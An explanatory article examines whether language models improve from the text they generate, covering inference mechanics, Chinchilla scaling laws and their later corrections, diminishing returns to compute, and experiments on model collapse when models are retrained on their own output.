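# Whether language models improve through the volume of text they produce, and how fast the returns to scale diminish

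## What the claim says and how a language model changes

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. The pieces are called tokens and average about three quarters of an English word. The model makes its estimates using its parameters (or weights), which are numbers that developers set during training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion of them. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer people's questions.

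The claim is that a language model does not improve by producing text, even if it writes trillions of words. People improve with practice, but producing text uses a model's parameters without changing them. A model that has written for millions of users over a year therefore has the same parameters as when its developer released it.

The claim is true as a description of how these products run. How much follows from it is less clear, because people can later use the text a model writes.

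### One sentence of training

Suppose a model partway through its training is given the start of a sentence from its training text, "She poured the tea into a", and the next word is "cup". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with 25 percent for "cup", 20 percent for "mug", 10 percent for "pot" and the rest spread over thousands of others. Its loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "cup", which is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The loss would have been zero if the model had given "cup" a probability of 100 percent, and about 4.6 if it had given it 1 percent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to interpret. Here it is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

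The training software then works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. Given the same words again, the model might now give "cup" a probability of 26 percent, for a loss of 1.35 and a perplexity of 3.85. It will probably also do a little better on sentences about coffee, because those predictions use many of the same parameters. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this step over a vast body of text. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens for V4. The loss that researchers report for a model is the average over many tokens.

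Later stages of training change the parameters in other ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and something scores them. For example, the model might attempt 17 × 24 eight times and get the correct answer, 408, in three of them. The software then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like those three more likely. Although the model wrote all of the text, its parameters would not have changed without the scores, which determine the direction of the adjustment.

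After the developer releases the model, a user types "She poured the tea into a", and the model again computes 26 percent for "cup". It draws a token at random according to its probabilities, perhaps "mug", adds it to the text and goes on to the next. Because there is no true continuation to compare the draw with, no loss is computed and the model is not adjusted. If a million people typed the same words, the model would still compute 26 percent for the last of them.

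### What the chips do when a model writes

*Is a compute crunch coming?*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes how hardware runs a language model. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The chips first process the user's whole prompt and save intermediate results in the KV cache, so that they don't have to recalculate them for later tokens. They then produce the answer one token at a time, reading the parameters and the cache from memory at each step. Generating text does not change the parameters. The only lasting products are the answer and the cache, which for a text of about 8,500 tokens takes up about 265 megabytes per user, less than a thousandth of the size of the model.

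The economics of the business depend on this arrangement. Fetching 500 gigabytes of parameters for one user's next token would be wasteful, so operators serve many users with each pass. In the essay's calculation, a rack of 72 chips keeps gaining throughput until it has about 870 simultaneous users. If one user's conversation changed the parameters, the model would change for the other 869 in the middle of an answer.

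Regular users of a chatbot may find that it has improved since last year, and they may well be right. If so, the developer has trained the model further, put a new one behind the same name, or changed the software around it. A company could in principle train on each day's conversations overnight, and companies do learn from their users' reactions in slower ways. But somebody has to decide which conversations to train on and what counts as a good answer in them, and the improvement depends on those decisions, which the volume of conversation does not determine.

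### Practice, notes and long memory

A person who writes every day has two things that a model lacks during inference. The first is feedback, such as when an editor cuts a paragraph, a reader misunderstands a sentence, or the writer rereads last week's draft and notices its faults. The second is a memory that the feedback changes, so the person writes the next piece slightly differently. People don't improve through volume alone either, since someone who never hears back from a reader can repeat the same mistake for decades.

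Developers can supply part of this from outside the model. Software can save notes from one conversation and put them in front of the model at the start of the next. The context, which is the text a model can take into account at once, has also become very long. In DeepSeek-V4 it is a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A user's corrections, a company's style guide and fifty worked examples all fit in that space, and a model will often do a task better with them there.

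This is the best practical reply to the claim. A note such as "check the units before answering" could improve every later answer, whether or not the parameters change. Without the notes, though, the model performs as it did before, so a user who doesn't have them gains nothing. Space for notes is also limited. A million tokens is about one part in 32 million of what V4 processed in pretraining. Longer text costs more to process because, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains, the computation per token and the size of the store both grow with the length of the text. DeepSeek has reduced both sharply, though they still grow. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token of the earlier V3.2, and a tenth of the store. Notes are also only as good as the judgement that went into them, and a model that records a wrong lesson will go on applying it.

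### How much text models produce

Google's chief executive said in *I/O 2026*, his speech at the company's developer conference in May, that its products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that (Pichai, 2026). "Processed" very likely covers the text the models read as well as the text they wrote, and Pichai did not give the split.

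The models read and write a total of about 107 trillion tokens a day. If they read eight tokens for every one they write, the ratio that the Epoch AI essay tries out on Google, they write about 12 trillion a day. Thompson (2026), a commentator who collects company disclosures on the subject, assumes a ratio of three to one where a company reports only a total, which would give about 27 trillion.

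Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has several times compared the output of language models with that of humanity. In February 2024 he wrote, in a post that Interconnects (2025) quotes, that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and all people on earth about 100 trillion, a ratio of one to a thousand. In August 2025 he told reporters that ChatGPT would at some point say more words a day than all humans if its growth continued, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). By December 2025 he was guessing at 10 trillion tokens a day for "an AI company", against 20,000 for each of 8 billion people, a ratio of one to sixteen. In the same remarks, reproduced in MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation*, he called these numbers "horribly rough" and the comparison silly, and added that a fair version would count only what the models write. His guess for an AI company is at least plausible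 in size. *State of AI* (2025), from the investment firm a16z, put OpenAI's API, the channel through which other companies' software calls its models, at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, though that number may include text the models read.

In February 2026, Thompson projected that the combined output of all models would pass humanity's by June, but a later estimate cited in the Epoch AI essay makes this doubtful. Thompson puts human output at about 176 trillion tokens a day, based on 16,000 spoken and written words per person. The later estimate is that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. If models read three tokens for every one they write, they would write 110 trillion a day, and at eight to one they would write about 49 trillion. Both figures are below the human total. But the essay also puts growth in volume at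 roughly tenfold a year, and at that pace even the larger gap would close in about seven months.

A training corpus is a more useful yardstick than human speech for judging how all this writing affects the models. Every one to three days, by the two estimates above, Google's models write as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. If writing text did for a model what training on text does, Google's models would go through the equivalent of more than a hundred pretraining runs a year. Yet developers don't value text by volume alone, even when people wrote it. Common Crawl, the standard snapshot of the open web, holds about 100 trillion raw tokens, and Interconnects reports that developers often use only 5 to 30 trillion of them for pretraining.

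### Where the text could still count

A language model can use more text to work on the problem at hand. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so longer reasoning can reach an answer that shorter reasoning misses. Reasoning models, which developers train to work this way, have lengthened answers from hundreds of tokens to sometimes tens of thousands. A model can also make many separate attempts at a problem and submit one of them. The answer may be much better, but the model's parameters stay fixed, so the next problem starts from the same model unless someone saves what the work produced.

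Saving a model's output makes it possible to train the model on it. In the tea sentence, a model that gives "cup" 26 percent and "mug" 20 percent will write them in those proportions over many draws. Training on that text teaches the model the proportions it already had, plus any chance errors, which can build up over several rounds into what researchers call model collapse. The raw output contains no new evidence about tea, so that has to come from elsewhere, such as an answer key that filters out wrong attempts, human text for the model to rewrite, or users' reactions. Experiments have to determine how little outside information is enough and whether a model can supply some of it itself.

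The text a model produces may also help a company's researchers build a better successor without entering the training data, since it can include programs, test results and plans for experiments. Pichai said that Google's internal use of AI developer tools had risen from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May, and that this scale "created a powerful feedback loop" which helped to improve Gemini 3.5. He did not say how much it helped, or whether the help came from faster programming, staff reporting faults or something else. OpenAI has been more cautious about its own numbers. Its researchers now spend around $600 a day each on tokens, and some spend over $7,000, but as ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports, the company expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many other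 bottlenecks.

The literal truth of the claim therefore leaves two questions open. The first is which of these uses of a model's output produce a better model, and what has to be added to the text before they do. The second is how quickly the returns diminish when a use does work, meaning how much less each further addition of text, data or computation improves the model than the one before.

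## Chinchilla: what more parameters, data and compute buy

Researchers have measured diminishing returns most thoroughly in pretraining. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss each one reaches, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. Developers use scaling laws to choose the size of their largest model before training it, because they can usually afford to train it only once. The best-known scaling law is named after Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022 to test it.

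### Two measurements that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. A model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly affected the loss, but the loss fell very regularly with scale. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided the model had enough text and training time. Each doubling of the text multiplied it by about 0.94 if the model was large enough. This relationship is a power law, and its returns diminish with scale. If a small model needs an extra million parameters to cut its loss by 5 percent, a model a thousand times larger needs an extra billion to cut its loss by the same percentage.

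Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of a larger computing budget should go into a larger model rather than more text. Their exponents imply that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because the loss falls slightly faster with text than with parameters. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that larger models learn more from each token and so need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers followed this advice, training both OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens.

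Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute between model size and text in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as size increases, because a model that is too small can't make full use of the text and one that is too large sees too little of it. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the results. Every method gave size and text nearly equal shares, so ten times the compute should go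 into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

By this estimate, Gopher was about four times too large. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by spending Gopher's compute budget on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they gave it and was cheaper to run.

It took another two years to find out why the two studies disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters and which developers normally lower as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a short run ended before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs and found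 that it explains little. They began by reproducing Kaplan's result, with the best model size growing as compute to the power of 0.84, and then corrected one thing at a time:

- Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the model's last layer, which is about 10 percent of the total in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. Counting it brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- They had raised the learning rate so slowly at the start that small models were still warming up when they should have finished. Fixing this gave 0.60.
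- Lowering the learning rate in step with the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, moved it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, Chinchilla's figure, even with no lowering of the learning rate at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had excluded the tables that translate tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's way of counting to Chinchilla's formula, for models as small as Kaplan's, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team had published. The two explanations overlap, and both papers support Chinchilla's result.

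Chinchilla's division of the budget has therefore outlasted Kaplan's, and the formula behind it has also held up fairly well. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a successor that usually predicts with smaller errors, but Chinchilla's formula still accounts for about 99 percent of the variation in the full sets of training runs on which the paper compares the two.

### The formula and the best division

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum of three parts:

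L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. After "She poured the tea into a", even a perfect model could not reliably predict whether the writer had chosen "cup" or "mug". A/N^α is the penalty for limited parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. Each penalty shrinks only as its own input grows, so a model of fixed size trained on unlimited text would still have a loss of E + A/N^α.

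Compute links N and D. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the adjustment, so C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a model twice as large can learn from only half as much text. The best division is the point at which moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing. Making the model 1 percent larger cuts the size penalty by about α percent, and giving up 1 percent of the text raises the text penalty by about β percent. At the best point these two changes cancel:

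α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) into this equation and solving it shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, so model size and the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion.

The answer depends on the constants, and the ones Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original runs from a chart in the paper, reading the loss of each run from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. The published margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. One of the original lead authors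 confirmed the cause. The team's fitting software had averaged the errors where it should have added them up, which made it stop too early. The new fit agrees with 20 tokens per parameter:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a new extraction of the same data. It confirms that model size and the amount of training text should grow together, and it puts the exponent's margin of error at more than forty times the published figure.

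### Ten and a hundred times the compute

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. The size penalty is 482.01 / (70 billion)^0.3478, or 0.0815, and the text penalty is 0.0752. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.974. Training takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the corrected formula, the best model for that budget has about 73 billion parameters, very close to what DeepMind built. The table scales size and text up equally from there.

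| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above E | Predicted loss | Perplexity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | 7.20 | |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 6.83 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 6.59 | 0.035 |

The second tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about two thirds as much as the first and takes ten times as much added compute, so the reduction per unit of added compute is about fifteen times smaller. Halving the loss above E takes about 49 times the compute, whatever the starting point. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the penalty for dividing a compute budget badly grows with the budget.

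Pretraining has kept improving despite this because developers have increased compute exponentially. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, beyond the last row of the table. By the formula, a fivefold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the loss above E.

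The third decimal in these predictions means little, because the standard error of E alone is 0.03 and every row extrapolates beyond the largest models in the fit, which had about 16 billion parameters. E also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so it is not a constant of the language. The pattern of diminishing gains is more reliable than the predicted values. The uncorrected constants give larger gains, 0.067 and 0.047, but the second is still smaller than the first.

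Leaving out E altogether makes a much bigger difference. Kaplan's law, which has no such term, predicts that every tenfold increase in compute will cut the loss by about 11 percent, while the corrected formula gives less than 3 percent at Chinchilla's scale. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve had to level off, and estimated that it would break down by about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which is close to Chinchilla's budget.

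Developers now deliberately train small models on more data than the best division calls for, which raises the loss less than one might expect. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards, and a smaller one is cheaper to run. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, give the example of Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version took 20 times as much training compute as the first Llama of about that size. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. If the corrected formula held for such a model, its loss would be 2.02, slightly worse than Chinchilla's for slightly more compute, but each token would cost about a ninth as much to generate.

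One more tenfold step in the table would take 44 trillion tokens, more than the share of Common Crawl that developers often use, and the supply of human text is limited. In the runs behind the formula, D counts human-written text that the models mostly saw once. The fit doesn't show that a trillion tokens written by a model would lower the loss as much as a trillion written by people.

### Small falls in loss and large gains in ability

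Most of a loss of 1.974 is irreducible, so even a small fall to 1.921 removes a third of what any model could still remove. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated the point by imagining random tokens added to the training text. These would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model less able, so a model's distance above the irreducible loss is a more meaningful measure than its total loss.

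Average loss can also hide large improvements, because many abilities affect only a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a larger model raises the probability of the right result from 10 to 90 percent. The larger model usually gets the arithmetic right where the smaller one usually failed, but its average loss is only 0.002 lower. The drop in loss from the first tenfold increase in the table is large enough for two dozen changes of that size. Long tasks magnify small differences further. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish 36 percent of fifty-step tasks without a mistake, and at 99 percent per step it will finish 61 percent.

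The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's. That gap is half the reduction expected from a tenfold increase in compute. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, Gopher averaged 54.4 percent and Chinchilla 65.1. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DeepMind also made small changes to the training software and to the way it cut text into tokens. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

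Narayanan and Kapoor object to inferring a model's usefulness from its loss. They argue that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, which is "more or less irrelevant to end users". Users care about new abilities, and no known law governs when those appear. If models learn only the tasks that their training text contains, more text will at some point stop helping, and the trend line will not show this in advance. They compare this with processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s once manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much for too little benefit.

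Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. The Chinchilla experiment is the best evidence so far on that question, and it counts against calling loss "irrelevant". Hoffmann and colleagues chose the model's size from measurements of loss alone, and the resulting model beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and did worse on only four of 62 BIG-bench tasks. This is only one comparison, but it would be hard to explain if loss had no bearing on what a model can do.

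The objection is much stronger for particular abilities. A developer can predict the loss of a model ten times as expensive and still not know what the model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models abruptly got better at once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

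### A benchmark that stops at 100 percent

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, directly against compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. He finds that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and concludes that scale alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence.

Shukla gets this number from an S-shaped curve anchored to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and such a curve flattens at the top by construction. His estimate falls from about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. The exponent of 0.34 that he uses for compute is Chinchilla's exponent for parameters. The compute exponent is about half as large, 0.178 according to Pearce and Song. He also seems to misplace one of the anchors, putting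 Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas 6ND with 15 trillion tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴.

Even with better data, the problem would remain that no model can score more than 100 percent. If a model's odds of answering a question correctly tripled with every tenfold increase in compute, its score would rise from 50 percent to 75, 90, 96.4 and then 98.8 percent. The gains would shrink from 25 points to 15, 6.4 and 2.4, so progress would appear to level off on a chart even though the odds had tripled each time. Near the top of the scale, a model that really had stopped improving could produce much the same chart. To tell the two apart, we would need a harder test on which both still had room to improve.

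### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the practical example people cite most often when discussing whether larger training runs are still worthwhile. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released that August, yet GPT-5 does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

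A better model trained with less compute does not refute the scaling law, because the law compares models trained in the same way. OpenAI changed its methods between the two models, and by 2025 developers were getting large gains from training reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The report cites an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Measuring the effect of GPT-4.5's extra compute would require comparing it with a smaller model trained by the same methods. GPQA Diamond also favours models that reason at length, so it may understate any gain in general knowledge from a larger pretraining run.

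The comparison shows that better methods could outweigh a larger training budget on hard science questions, and costs make this plausible. The report estimates that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million and projects that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. At constant prices, raising spending from $500 million to $5 billion would remove about a third of the loss above E. A method that made training three times as efficient would remove nearly a fifth of it, for the cost of the research needed to find the method.

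## A small model retrained on its own unfiltered text

In the Chinchilla formula, loss falls as training tokens increase, and models can write tokens much faster than people can. The simplest way to use that output is to train the next model on it without checking or rewriting it. In most experiments with small models, this led to model collapse, in which models get worse from one generation to the next. How much worse they get depends mainly on whether the original text stays in the training data.

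### Nine generations of OPT-125m

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had already pretrained, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller body of text) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. Each later generation trained on the data set that the previous one had written.

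Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on the Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. A later generation trained on artificial text would also reach 34 if it learned as much as the first generation did from the real articles, and would stay at 115 if it learned nothing.

When the researchers kept none of the original text, the later models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or that it rose by 20 to 28 points, from 34 to between 54 and 62. Shumailov and colleagues do not explain how a starting value of 20 would fit with the 34 they report for the model trained on real text. On both readings, the models kept more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, a fall in loss of 1.22, and a rise to between 54 and 62 would reverse 38 to 49 percent of that fall. If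 perplexity instead fell from 115 to 20 and then rose to 28, the models lost about a fifth of the improvement. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

The samples look worse than these averages suggest. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph on Revival architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Such repetition was common, but penalising it made the later models even worse, with about twice the perplexity.

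### Why rare content disappears

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They attribute both to errors that build up from one generation of the model to the next. The main one is sampling error, which arises because a finite text leaves out some of what its writer could have written. A network may also be too limited to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks will assign probability to values between them that never occur. Finally, the training procedure may fail to find the best parameters even when the network is large enough and the data are unlimited.

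Sampling error is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any given sentence, and a model writes 1,000 sentences. The probability that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If the phrase is missing and the next model learns exactly the proportions in its training text, it will give the phrase a probability of zero, and the phrase can't return in later generations. If the phrase survives, it can be lost the same way in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53 percent after two generations and 84 percent after ten.

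Common words can also disappear, but they take longer. If a model continues the tea sentence with "cup" 26 percent of the time and "mug" 20 percent, only one word will remain after enough generations of retraining, and there is a 26 percent chance that it will be "cup".

Real networks rarely give any phrase a probability of exactly zero, so a lost phrase can occasionally return. Larger samples also make the loss less likely. A sample of 10,000 sentences has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing the phrase. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly concludes, in more general terms, that training sets of constant size lose information irreversibly over the generations, and that growing the sets fast enough can prevent this. Producing more text therefore helps here only by preserving what the first model had already learned.

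Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, followed 17 features of English through eleven generations of five models. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, question marks fell by 92 percent and passive constructions by 56 percent, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Across the five models, a feature's decline correlated more strongly with the number of nested grammatical relations it requires (rank correlation 0.54) than with how rare it was at the start (0.23). Liu's explanation is that a model has to make several correct choices in a row to form a question, so small errors multiply. However, exclamation marks, which need no grammar, also almost vanished from GPT-2's text, and in GPT-2 alone the link with grammar could be due to chance.

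GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13 over the same generations. This means only that the model's text had become easier for it to predict, although the same fall on human text would be a large improvement.

### Beam search and model size

One objection to the OPT experiment is that its method of generating text removes rare content by itself, before sampling error has any effect. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and returns the best one at the end, whereas chatbots normally draw tokens at random. In the tea sentence, beam search would produce "cup" almost every time.

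Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) partially tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained sequences of models on text sampled at random at a temperature of 1.0, which follows the model's own probabilities exactly, or 0.3, which strongly favours the most likely tokens. Models trained only on their predecessor's text got worse at both temperatures, and faster at 0.3. Beam search probably sped up the collapse of OPT-125m, but collapse also happens without it.

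The model's small size is a harder objection to dismiss. Shumailov and colleagues decided against pretraining larger models from scratch because of the carbon emissions. Liu found the same kind of decline in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than 500 times larger. Collapse is therefore not limited to one very small model, but we don't know from these experiments how fast it would happen in a very large one.

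### Replacing the original text or adding to it

The most important objection is that developers don't throw away their human text whenever they release a model. Old books and web pages stay available, and new text joins them. To compare replacing text with accumulating it, Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. In one series, the next model trained only on the new stories. In the other, it trained on the new stories and all the earlier ones, including the original set.

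Loss on the original kind of story rose over the generations with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. The accumulating models also had more text to train on, so the researchers ran a third series in which the training set grew just as fast but came entirely from the latest model. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so volume alone did not explain the benefit of keeping the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those TinyStories originals, so the protection came from keeping text from a better source and did not require that a human wrote it.

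For a much simpler kind of model, the researchers could prove how large the error gets. In linear regression, a model predicts a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. The first model learns from T examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Each later model learns from labels that its predecessor produced, with fresh noise added. If new data replace old, the error after g generations is

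σ²d/(T − d − 1) × g

If data accumulate, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because its terms shrink as 1/g². The data from generation g make up only 1/g of the collection when they are added, so their noise shifts the fitted weights by 1/g as much, and squaring this gives 1/g². The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

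| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's data only, constant amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's data only, growing amount | 1 | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Even in the last row, the error rises by more than half. Accumulation prevents a much larger increase in this model, but the hundredth generation is still worse than the first, despite having a hundred times as much data. In an experiment that accumulated images of faces, the error also kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

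Accumulation also takes more compute each round, because the tenth model has to train on ten times as much data as the first. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore tried a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each generation on a fixed-size subset. The share of original text in the subset shrinks with every round. Performance declined, but the decline was "slow and gradual rather than explosive".

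The preprint of that work, *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), describes a further experiment with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on mixtures of real examples and examples the model had written. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, a small amount of synthetic text lowered the loss. When real examples were plentiful, adding synthetic ones nearly always raised the loss. Some data sets of only real examples gave better results than mixtures with ten times as many real examples. At least in fine-tuning, a developer with plenty of good text may gain more by removing the model's output than by collecting more human text.

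### Does a small share of synthetic text stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that even if only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, larger and larger training sets can stop improving a model. They prove this for linear regression. In the simplest case, with T examples of which a share p is synthetic, the error is approximately

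σ²d/T + p²c²

Here c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't affect the second, so the error levels off at p²c².

The proof shows that a small synthetic share eventually limits progress, but the error floor may be so low that a developer never comes near it. Suppose that σ² and c² are both 1 and the model has 100 inputs. With 10 percent synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, which is the error that purely real data would leave after 10,000 examples. With 1 percent, the floor is 0.0001, which purely real data would reach after a million examples.

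This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who prove that the error doesn't grow without limit over the generations if data accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that even a bounded error has a floor that more data can't lower if the synthetic part has a fixed fault. How far this applies depends on whether the fault really is fixed. Text that an old model left on the web will always contain the same mistakes, but a better model should make fewer, which would reduce c² and lower the floor.

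The evidence from language models is weaker than the proof. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and another GPT-2 model's versions of them. With synthetic text in the mix, the models improved more slowly as they trained on more tokens. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but their runs did not show a clear plateau. They also trained models of three sizes, from 124 million to 204 million parameters, on synthetic text alone. The larger models did better when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse when trained on more than about 30 billion.

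*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) points to a significant gap between forecasts of model collapse and what developers have achieved with synthetic data. In its experiments with a single round of training, textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often made the next model worse, even when mixed with a lot of human text. Most of the benefits came from human text that a model had rephrased.

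### AI text on the web

None of these experiments shows that AI text on the web has harmed a model in public use, because the researchers retrained small models on text whose origin they controlled. A comparable test of a large commercial model would require training it twice, with and without the AI text in its web data, and changing nothing else. The progress of commercial models doesn't show that AI text is harmless, because gains from better methods could hide some harm.

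In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) write that the extent and inevitability of collapse are still debated. They say developers respond by cleaning their data, watermarking their models' output to recognise it later, setting rules for synthetic data or, in some cases, remaining in "blissful ignorance".

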